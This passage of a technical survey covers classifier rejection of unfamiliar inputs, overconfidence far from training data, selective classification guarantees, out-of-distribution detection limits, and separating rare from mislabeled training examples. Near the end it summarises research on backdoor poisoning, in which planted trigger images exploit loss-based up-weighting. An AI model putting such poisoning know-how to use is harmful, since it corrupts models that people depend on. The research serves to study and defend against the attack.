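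The same method worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as class 1,001, about seven times as many as in each ordinary class, because fewer did not help. After one round, the median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that the generated patterns are easier to tell from natural photographs than from MNIST digits, since a digit is only a few simple strokes.

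Nguyen and colleagues also checked what the extra class had learned. On the website Picbreeder, people had used the same kind of formula to make pictures, choosing the ones they liked in each generation until the result looked like something they could name. The original ImageNet network's top answer was often related to the name people chose. The retrained network had never seen these pictures, and it put 45 of the 70 tested into the class for fooling images. It had learned to recognize how a picture was made, so it rejected pictures that people could recognize along with those they could not.

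## What can be guaranteed on inputs unlike the training data

Training a network on outliers teaches it to reject similar inputs, and a threshold guarantee holds only while the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the labeled examples. Neither method guarantees anything about kinds of input that nobody collected. Researchers have tried to get stronger guarantees by having a classifier reject inputs that lie far from its training data. They have also tried having it reject an input when rules that fit the training data equally well give different answers.

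### Why confidence rises far from the data

Many classifiers contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

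The proof multiplies an input by a growing number t, which moves it outward along a straight line. As long as no ReLU unit switches between zero and positive, every class score changes at a constant rate. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. A straight line can't return to such a region after leaving it, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the score for class i is

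gᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢt

The class with the largest b pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its probability approaches 100%. Here is an invented example with three classes:

| t | Score for 0 (1 + 0.1t) | Score for 1 (2 + 0.2t) | Score for 7 (0.3t) | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1, with 67% |
| 50 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 7, with 95% |
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 30 | 7, with 99.97% |

The argument holds only if the classes have different rates in the final region, which Hein and colleagues expect of any normally trained network. A softmax threshold can't reject these inputs because the network's confidence on them approaches its maximum. Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger t. With T = 10, confidence falls to 63% at t = 100 but is back above 99.9% at t = 1,000.

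The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, as some sensor readings can. It doesn't apply directly to images, because a pixel can't be brighter than white.

Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do become uncertain far from their training data. In these networks, each class's score is a weighted sum of functions centered on the training examples, and each function fades to zero with distance. Far from all the examples, the scores are all close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input must be for this to happen. With ten classes, functions of the form exp(−distance²) and a total difference of 100 between any two classes' weights, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% once the nearest training example is at least 2.64 units away. They describe proving a similar result for a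 class of ordinary neural networks as a very important open problem.

### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solve the problem at large distances with a reject class that has a different kind of score. The known classes keep their usual scores, which are weighted sums of the network's features. The score of the extra class uses the squares of the features:

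g_reject = w₁f₁² + w₂f₂² + … + b, with every w positive

As features grow, a score based on their squares eventually exceeds any weighted sum of them. Suppose a network has one feature f, two known classes with scores 3f and 2f, and an extra class with the score 0.1f² − 5. At f = 5 the scores are 15, 10 and −2.5, and the first class gets 99.3% of the probability. At f = 40 they are 120, 80 and 155, and the extra class gets practically all of it.

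For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class ends up with the highest probability in almost every direction. For other networks, they prove only that confidence in a known class never tends to 100%.

Both results hold in the limit and don't give a distance at which the extra class becomes the most probable. In the example, it overtakes the first class only at about f = 32. At f = 30 the first class still gets 99.3%, even if no training example had a feature above 10. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the extra class will catch an unfamiliar input close to the training data, such as a Ж given to a digit reader. To catch such inputs, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a set of outliers, so the results depend on which outliers the set contains.

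Networks with layer normalization don't have this form of the problem. Layer normalization rescales the features of each input separately to a standard size, so the scores computed from them stay within fixed limits however large the input is. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, normally use it or something similar. Confidence can still be high within those limits. If one score can exceed the others by 10, a three-class network can assign a class more than 99.9% confidence on an unfamiliar input. Batch normalization, which rescales features by constants from the training set, does not limit the scores of distant inputs.

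### Answering only where the possible rules agree

Distance from the training data is a poor guide to which inputs a classifier will get wrong. A better test might be whether the training data determine the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a theory of learning on this idea. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. Inputs then arrive one at a time, and the learner either answers or replies "I don't know". It sees the correct label only after an "I don't know". A single wrong answer counts as failure, so the aim is to limit the number of times the learner declines without making any errors.

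With a finite class of rules and correct labels, the learner answers if all the rules that fit the labels so far agree. Otherwise it replies "I don't know", receives the label and deletes every rule that predicted a different label.

Suppose a post office charges extra for parcels above a weight limit. The limit is 4 kg, but the learner knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4 kg.

| Parcel | Limits still possible | Reply | Label received | Limits left |
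|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | 1, 2, 3, 4 | I don't know | No charge | 2, 3, 4 |
| 50 kg | 2, 3, 4 | Charge | None | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2.5 kg | 2, 3, 4 | I don't know | No charge | 3, 4 |
| 3.5 kg | 3, 4 | I don't know | No charge | 4 |

When the remaining rules disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each "I don't know" removes at least one rule. The learner can therefore say "I don't know" at most three times with four rules, and at most N − 1 times with N rules, even if an opponent chooses the parcels. It also answers correctly for the 50 kg parcel, although it has never seen one nearly as heavy, but only because every rule on the list agrees about heavy parcels. If the post office refused parcels over 30 kg, no rule on the list would be true, and their shared answer would be wrong.

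A short list of rules can cover a huge number of inputs. In one of Li, Littman and Walsh's examples, a bar has one regular who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner predicts whether a given group will fight. With 20 regulars, there are more than a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner therefore never needs to answer "I don't know" more than 379 times.

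Other classes are much worse, such as rules that require certain yes-or-no features, out of n, to be present. A learner that may guess can find the right rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for 40 features.

### What one wrong label does

The method deletes rules permanently, so it depends on every label being correct. Suppose a clerk mistakenly labels the 2.5 kg parcel "charge". The learner deletes the limits of 3 and 4 kg and keeps only 2 kg. With only one rule left, no disagreement is possible, so it never again outputs "I don't know". It charges extra for every parcel between 2 and 4 kg, and this error is never corrected, because the learner receives labels only when it declines to answer.

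Asking for several labels before deleting a rule makes this less likely. If the clerk is wrong 10% of the time, the true limit has a 27% chance of being deleted somewhere in the three steps. Taking a majority of five labels at each step reduces this to about 2.5%, but requires 15 labels instead of three. The 2.5% figure holds only if the clerk's errors are independent, and a clerk who has misread the price list will give the same wrong label all five times.

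Li, Littman and Walsh calculate the cost of noise in two standard problems. To learn how often a biased coin lands heads, one observation would be enough if the learner could see the probability itself. When it sees only the tosses, it needs

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

observations to be within ε of the true value with a failure probability of at most δ. That is 185 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and about 18,400 for ε = 0.01. For a linear function of k variables, the limit rises from k without noise to roughly k³/ε⁴ with it.

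### Agreement with a fixed training set

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) applies the same rule to a classifier that learns from an ordinary training set and gets no labels afterwards. The classifier answers only where all the hypotheses in its class that fit the training data agree. If the true labelling function is in that class and the training labels are correct, every answer is right. The paper also proves that no other method with this guarantee can have higher coverage.

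Any answers given are certain to be correct wherever new inputs come from, as long as the true rule stays the same, but the share of inputs that get an answer (the coverage) does depend on their source. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for a finite hypothesis class and new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/m for m training examples. For an infinite class, coverage may be zero even when the distribution is unchanged.

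Suppose all inputs lie on a circle, all have the label "positive", and the hypotheses are straight lines with positives on one side. Any new point falls between two training points, so some line separates it from every training point. The training data therefore can't rule out that the new point is negative, and the classifier rejects every input it hasn't seen. An ordinary classifier that always answered "positive" would make no errors.

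This is a worst case. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that linear classifiers reach useful coverage when the inputs come from a mixture of bell curves. They also show how to apply the rule without listing every possible line. For each new input, the program makes two versions of the training set, one with the input labeled positive and one with it labeled negative. If a line can separate the classes in both versions, the data allow either answer and the program rejects the input.

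*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) turns these rejections into requests for labels, much as in "knows what it knows" learning. When the data come from a mixture of Gaussians, training a linear classifier this way requires far fewer labels.

### When the new inputs can be anything

Requiring every fitting hypothesis to agree is too strict, as the circle example shows. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this requirement and still allows the new inputs to come from any distribution or from an opponent who knows the classifier. The learner receives labeled training examples and a batch of unlabeled new inputs. The true rule must be in the hypothesis class and must not change between training and use.

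The unlabeled batch is essential. Any realistic classifier makes some errors, and an opponent who finds a misclassified input can submit it a thousand times. Each copy looks ordinary, so a method that judges inputs one at a time would accept them all. A method can detect that an unusual number of inputs lie in the same place only by examining the whole batch.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

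1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples.
2. Search for another classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which h and c disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. This works because the true rule agrees with h on every training example, which makes it a possible c. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on those examples, and the search could not have stopped.

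Rejectron gives a sensible result on the circle. With 1,000 training points and 1,000 new points from the same distribution, a line that avoids the training points can cut off only the new points in one gap, normally about ten at most. That is less than ε = 2% of the batch, so Rejectron accepts everything. If an opponent puts 300 of the new points into a single gap, some line cuts off 30% of the batch, and Rejectron rejects that gap.

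The guarantee limits two quantities: the share of new inputs that the classifier answers wrongly, and the share of training-like inputs that it rejects. It can't promise few rejections among the new inputs, because if all of them are shoes, a digit reader should reject all of them. Instead, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

rejection rate on new inputs ≤ rejection rate on training-like inputs + V

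V is the total variation distance, the smallest share of inputs that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If 10% of the new inputs are shoes and the rest are ordinary digits, V is 0.1.

The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with nine features, v is 10. With a 5% failure probability, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 new inputs, the proven upper limits are 57% wrong answers and 29% rejections of training-like inputs, which are too high to be useful. With a million of each, the limits fall to 6.8% and 3.4%. Goldwasser and colleagues show that limits of this kind cannot shrink faster than in proportion to √(v/n), where n is the number of examples in each set.

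Noise also weakens what can be guaranteed. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of the data, no method can guarantee errors and rejections much below √η. For η = 1%, that is on the order of 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lowercase letters. In demonstrations, they gave it either capitals mixed with lowercase letters or many copies of letters it misread. A version of Rejectron that compares the training and new inputs without using labels kept accuracy high, and most of the inputs it rejected were capitals or repeated letters.

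### Paying for each rejection

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's costs, where an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d. Their method considers what the total cost would be if each classifier that fits the training labels were the true one, and chooses the rejections that minimize the highest of these costs. It needs only the training data, the unlabeled batch, the hypothesis class and d, not knowledge of either distribution.

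For the ordinary batch of 1,000 points on the circle, rejecting every point at a penalty of d = 0.1 each would give a total loss of 100. Answering every point would give a loss of at most about 10, because only one gap could be negative. The method therefore answers nearly all of them, although the training data don't determine the label of any of them.

Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected cost per input is at most

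d × V + 2v log₂(3n) / n

The first part of the bound is the loss from rejecting only the inputs that don't fit the training distribution. The second is the standard bound for learning from n examples when the distribution doesn't change. With d = 0.1, V = 0.1, v = 10 and n = 10,000, the loss is at most 0.04 per input, which is far more useful than Rejectron's bounds for the same amount of data. The improvement comes from measuring one total loss on the new inputs instead of separately limiting rejections of inputs that resemble the training data.

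Both methods also need a great deal of computation, because they repeatedly search for the classifier with the fewest errors on some data set, which is NP-hard even for many simple classes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that accepting or rejecting a whole batch at once is no easier than deciding on each input separately, unless one assumes something about the training distribution.

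Their proof turns a method that accepts or rejects whole batches into one that accepts or rejects single inputs. If the method accepts a batch, its classifier can label every input in it. If it rejects the batch, the difference it detected between the batch and the training data gives a very weak test for telling a single new input from a training one. Klivans and colleagues combine many such tests to divide the input space into regions, and reject inputs in regions that contain almost no training data. An efficient batch method for linear classifiers would therefore also solve the long-standing open problem of learning DNF formulas, which are rules made of several alternative lists of conditions.

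There are two known ways around this. Klivans and colleagues let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the batch, which gives an efficient method for linear classifiers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the training distribution has a simple, known form. For DNF formulas of size s over k random bits, it reduces the running time from roughly k^(√s) to roughly k^(log² s). Photographs and text don't have such a simple distribution, so this second result doesn't yet give a guarantee for ordinary classifiers.

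*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions. A system that has learned by imitation can stop partway through a sequence when its environment no longer behaves as it did in training.

### Why no detector works for everything

Rejectron looks for inputs that the classifier might get wrong, whereas out-of-distribution detection tries to decide whether an input comes from the training distribution, usually without examples of outliers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn to do this for every combination of known and unfamiliar data. One obstacle is that the two can overlap, and no detector can always be right about an image that could come from either.

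Even without overlap, detection can fail because a finite training set leaves gaps. An input in a gap could be an ordinary example that the sample missed or the first example of something new. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition in principle, but the number of possible images is astronomically large even at small sizes. "Learnable" means that the error becomes small with enough data, which may be more than anyone could collect.

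*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) looks for assumptions that make the problem solvable. One is that every outlier is more than a distance τ from every possible known input. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer known inputs as the training examples cover more of the region where known inputs occur. The problem is also solvable if known inputs and outliers don't overlap and the density of at least one of the two groups changes smoothly from place to place.

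Filling a region can take an enormous amount of data. If the range of each variable is divided into ten equal parts, a square has 100 cells and the space of 28-by-28 images has 10⁷⁸⁴. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, which may be why detection works. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because the data in common tests have convenient properties such as a gap. The gap is likely to be much smaller for near outliers, such as pickup trucks given to a network trained to recognize cars and trucks, and detectors do badly on those.

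Using a single confidence score adds another limit, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues about it. Many images usually share the same score, so someone could choose one image for each score and repeat it as often as that score occurs in the training data. The resulting collection would look nothing like the training data, but its scores would have exactly the same distribution, so no threshold on that score could separate the two.

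Even with unlabeled data from actual use, it isn't always possible to tell whether the normal inputs have changed or outliers have appeared. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares two situations. In the first, handwriting has become untidier, so more of the digits get unusual scores. In the second, the digits are unchanged, but 10% of the inputs are outliers with scores like those of the most unusual 5% of digits. The two situations can produce identical unlabeled scores, so any method that sets its threshold from those scores must treat them alike. If it may reject no more than 5% of real digits in the first situation, it can catch only about 34% of the outliers in the second. Someone who knew that the digits had not changed could catch all the outliers while rejecting 5% of real digits.

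Rejectron has this problem too. It limits rejections only for inputs like the training data, so there is no guaranteed limit on how often it rejects writing from people whose handwriting has changed.

### Ambiguity detection and the five burritos

In AI safety, the same problem is called ambiguity detection: a system should recognize when its training data leave a question open and ask a person. In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) considers a system that predicts how a person would answer questions, when one wrong prediction could be catastrophic. The proposed system keeps 100 expert predictors, answers when all those with a good record nearly agree, and otherwise asks the person. This is "knows what it knows" learning, which jessicat notes is hard to extend beyond a small set of experts or linear predictors.

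*Open-Category Classification*, a forum post, begins with an example from a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone shows a system five burritos. The simplest rule that separates them from a few other objects might also accept a rolled-up towel. Yudkowsky wants a rule that accepts the five burritos and "covers as little area as possible", while still accepting a new burrito that isn't an exact copy.

The post turns this into a loss with three parts: the classification error, a penalty for complicated rules, and a penalty for the share of the input space that the classifier assigns to known classes. The complexity penalty is meant to stop the classifier from drawing a tiny region around each of the five examples. More burritos of a new shape would raise the classification error until enlarging the region lowered the total loss.

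The difficulty is measuring the share of the input space. Nearly all possible images look like static, so burritos and towels together fill a negligible part of the space, and accepting towels would barely change the penalty. The post therefore suggests measuring volume in the output of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers. This helps only if the autoencoder, which has also learned from familiar images, puts towels and burritos in different places. *Ambiguity Detection*, an earlier version of the post, warned that this might bring back the assumption that new data resemble the training data. The later version proposes the autoencoder anyway, on the grounds that only the volumes need to be approximately right. Neither version tests the idea experimentally.

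Both versions also wrongly object that "knows what it knows" learning assumes independent inputs from one fixed distribution, when Li, Littman and Walsh let an opponent choose the inputs. A much more serious objection in both versions is that nobody has an efficient method for hypothesis classes as complex as neural networks.

The agreement rule is hard to use with large networks. Its guarantee requires the hypothesis class to contain the true rule, which favors a very flexible class. But large networks can memorize even random labels, so for almost any answer to a new input, the class will usually contain a network that fits all the training data and gives that answer. A learner that answered only when all the networks that fit the data agreed would reject nearly everything. Hypotheses in a narrower class would agree more often, but if the class left out the true rule, they could agree on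 a wrong answer.

The numerical guarantees have the same problem. If v is a million, which is modest for a network with many millions of weights, Rejectron's limit on errors is above 100% even with 100 million examples.

In practice, developers often train a few networks and reject inputs on which the networks disagree. This can improve the ranking of inputs, but it checks only a few of the networks that would fit the data. In the parcel example, a learner that kept only the limits of 1 and 2 kg would find that they agree completely about a 3 kg parcel, and would charge for it wrongly. Networks with the same design and training data are especially likely to share such mistakes.

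Khosravani's *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) makes the rule workable by narrowing the class. The method keeps a network's features fixed and considers only final classification layers whose scores can't change too quickly as the features change. It answers when every such layer that fits the known labels gives the same answer. For example, if a labeled 7 must win by a margin of at least 1, and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between features, then every allowed layer will classify any input less than half a unit away as a 7. This includes a shoe if the network gives it almost the same features as the labeled 7.

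## When rare or new patterns are mistaken for noise in training data

Developers also reject examples when they clean a model's training data to remove wrong labels. They usually look for labels with a high loss, which means that the model gives them a low probability. But correct labels can have a high loss too.

Suppose a digit classifier halfway through training gives the label of each of these three images a probability of 2%. Each image then has a loss of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9.

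| Image | Label | Reason for the high loss | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 3 | 8 | The label is wrong | Correct the label or drop the image |
| A 7 with a bar through its stem | 7 | Few writers in the data cross their sevens | Keep the image and collect more like it |
| The letter Ж | 8 | The annotator had only ten labels to choose from | Add a class, or use the image to train a reject category |

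Dropping all three examples removes the mislabeled 3, but it also keeps the model from learning to read barred sevens and the developer from finding out that the data contain letters.

*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) gives a medical example of a hidden class. Community health centers without CT scanners record lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on their records has no class for lung cancer, so the cancer cases look like unusual cases of asthma or pneumonia.

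### Small-loss selection

Small-loss selection trains a network only on the examples with the lowest losses. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) explains why this often works. Deep networks learn general patterns first, so they fit correct labels before they memorize wrong ones, as long as most labels in each class are correct. Examples with wrong labels therefore tend to have higher losses early in training.

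Co-teaching, a well-known version, trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest losses and the other network trains on them. The share they leave out depends on how many labels the developer believes are wrong.

A training set of 10,000 examples might contain 500 with wrong labels and 300 correct examples of a rare group. If these 800 have the highest losses, dropping the top 8% removes all the wrong labels and the whole rare group. The developer may not notice. If the group also makes up 3% of the test set, misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and the improvement from removing the wrong labels could hide that drop.

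Knowing the exact number of wrong labels wouldn't solve the problem. If the 800 highest losses are in random order and the developer drops only the top 5%, the 500 dropped examples will be about 312 wrong labels and 188 correct rare cases.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, found a similar problem with photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. They gave about 20% of the training images wrong labels, favoring classes that a network tended to confuse. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labeled images of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labeled image of two small classes. Those discarded images had higher losses than most of the mislabeled images in the data set. Co-teaching's accuracy on the two small classes was zero.

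Co-teaching's overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training on the same labels. When half the labels were wrong, Co-teaching had the higher overall accuracy, 65.7% against 55.4%, but it still did worse than ordinary training on most classes other than the largest.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) recommends averaging each example's loss over training and comparing it only with examples that have the same label. This would keep the selection from dropping a whole class of lesions, but it wouldn't protect the barred sevens, which would still have higher losses than the ordinary sevens. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives a small bonus to examples that the network has rarely selected, so that some high-loss examples are also selected. The bonus has to stay small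 because many of those examples are mislabeled.

### Why one rare example can be worth memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an example unlike any other in the data can be important enough to keep when the data has a long tail, meaning that many types of input are rare individually but common as a group. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles and in many settings.

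A data set with a long tail contains many types only once. The model often can't work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, so it has to memorize it. Feldman measures memorization as

(chance of predicting the label after training on all the data) − (chance of predicting it after training on everything except that example)

Suppose two types of example each appear once in a data set of n examples. If one has a frequency of around 1/n, it is likely to come up again in use, and memorizing its one example helps with later examples of that type. If the other is much rarer, its example is an outlier and the type will probably never come up again. The learner can't distinguish the two from a single appearance of each, so it has to memorize the outliers to be sure of keeping the useful examples.

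Feldman turns this into a limit on accuracy:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-time examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a type that appears exactly once in the data. Suppose there are 50,000 types, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a data set of 50,000 examples, about 8,500 (17%) are the only example of their type, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. If a model learned nothing from these examples, its error would rise by 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or 8 percentage points. With ten classes, the model would guess a tenth of them correctly, which reduces the added error to about 7 points. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%.

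The argument also covers some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any other label, the learner should memorize it, even though some of these labels will be wrong. A 3 labeled 8 is different because thousands of other 3s show the correct label, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorization can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory's assumptions fit typical data sets.

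Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that hadn't. About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, and the high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and wrong labels. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. If the memorized images had been mostly noise, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

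Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorized training images that raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found at least one for 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and exactly one for 1,298 of these. In most pairs, the two images looked similar. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare features can also help with inputs that combine them.

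*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, points out that useful rare examples and mislabeled ones can both have high memorization scores, but that their effect on the model's predictions for other inputs can tell them apart. However, Feldman and Zhang had to train thousands of networks to measure that effect, and it reveals a useful rare example only if the test set contains something similar.

### Giving hard examples more weight

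Some methods do the opposite of small-loss selection and train more on the examples with high loss. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use two steps:

1. Train a network for a limited time and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on the same data, but repeat each listed example a fixed number of times.

"Just Train Twice" tests its method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which a network must tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds in the training set appear over water, so an ordinary network learns to rely on the background. It classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 72.6% of the water birds on land. The method raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy to 93.3%.

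Only about 1% of the training images showed water birds on land. The list included 87.5% of these images, and they made up 19% of the list. Many of the other listed images came from groups that were also difficult for the first network, such as land birds over water.

Wrong labels get the extra weight too. If a developer puts twenty copies of each of the 800 high-loss examples into the set of 10,000 in place of the originals, the rare group grows from 3% to 24% of the training data, and the wrong labels grow from 5% to 40%.

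Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured this effect on Waterbirds by switching some of the training labels at random. Two of the methods in the table, Group DRO and AFR, give more weight to groups or examples with high loss. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbors. POTER is Jo and colleagues' own method. The figures are accuracy on the worst group:

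| Method | No added wrong labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

POTER compares each training image with a small set of checked images that have the same label and come from the rare groups. It gives more weight to images with similar features, instead of using the loss to set the weights. A land bird labeled as a water bird usually looks unlike the checked water birds, so it gets little weight. When 60% of the labels in the rare groups were wrong, POTER still had a worst-group accuracy of 78.3%. KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%, probably because wrong labels outnumbered correct ones among the neighbors. But POTER needs checked examples of the rare groups, and Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing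 from them.

Attackers can exploit up-weighting by planting bad examples in the training data. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) added images with a trigger pattern and a wrong label to Waterbirds, so that the network would misclassify any image with the trigger. The first step of Just Train Twice selected 98.5% of the planted images and 94.6% of the water birds on land for up-weighting. In one experiment, the extra weight raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defenses that remove suspicious examples removed rare examples along with the planted ones, which in one case lowered worst-group accuracy from 55% to 41%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a rule based on loss can't distinguish rare examples from planted ones.

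Dropping high-loss examples makes sense when most of them are mislabeled and the rest of the data already contains the right answers, while giving them more weight makes sense when the labels are reliable and the model does badly on a group that matters. Loss is high in both cases, so the developer needs other information to choose. In the set of 10,000, a person who checked a random 50 of the 800 suspect examples would find about 31 wrong labels and 19 correct ones, enough to show that the developer should neither drop all 800 nor give them all more weight.

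Just Train Twice also depends on outside information, because developers choose its settings using a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A validation set of 119 images was enough to avoid this, but someone had to know which groups to label. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a carefully labeled set to choose the weights, and reports that worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the rest of the data were wrong.

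### Separating noise from what the model has not learned yet

Developers can also follow how each example's loss changes during training. *ProSelfLC* (2022) shows the loss on correctly labeled data falling steadily during ordinary training, while the loss on mislabeled data drops only late. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) describes O2U-Net, a method that repeatedly moves a network between underfitting and overfitting and uses each example's loss history to estimate whether its label is wrong.

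Rare examples can also be slow to learn, so their losses may fall late. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests that losses stay consistently high for rare groups but are erratic for wrong labels. When 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, giving more weight to the examples with the highest losses worked better than giving it to random examples. This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly, and the results for Group DRO and AFR at the same noise rates suggest that developers can't rely on it.

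In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary training didn't separate rare examples from mislabeled ones. They built training sets from CIFAR images with 60% typical examples, 20% rare ones and 20% with shuffled labels. The probabilities the network assigned to the labels of rare and mislabeled examples overlapped heavily, and the overlap grew as training went on.

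Data augmentation, which here meant adding flipped and cropped versions of the images, separated unusual images from mislabeled ones much better. A new crop of an unusual horse gives the network more practice with unusual horses, but a new crop of a horse labeled as a donkey only repeats a label that conflicts with those of other horses. The separation was clearest when D'souza and colleagues augmented just the 20% of images whose labels had the lowest probability. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) explains this as a test for reducible uncertainty, since augmentation acts as extra data.

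In one version of the experiment, the "rare" images were ordinary CIFAR images that appeared once, while the typical ones appeared twice. Another version used images that fit poorly with the rest of the collection, and gave consistent results. Still, augmentation only varies the examples a developer already has, so cropping photographs of one unusual horse doesn't show what other unusual horses look like.

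Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use a second model trained on separate data, the holdout set. They calculate

reducible holdout loss = current model's loss on the example − second model's loss on the example

and train the current model on the examples with the highest values. These losses are invented:

| Example | Current model | Second model | Reducible holdout loss |
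|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Learnable rare case | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Common case already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rare case from a group missing from the holdout set | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The separate data doesn't help predict a random wrong label, so the second model's loss on that label is also high. The second model can predict the rare case, which shows that the case is learnable.

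The formula estimates how much training on an example would reduce the loss on the holdout set. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every example. By Bayes' rule, this reduction equals the amount by which training on the holdout set would reduce the loss on the example. The exact calculation would keep updating the second model with the current model's training data, but Mindermann and colleagues train it once, on the holdout set alone, to save computation.

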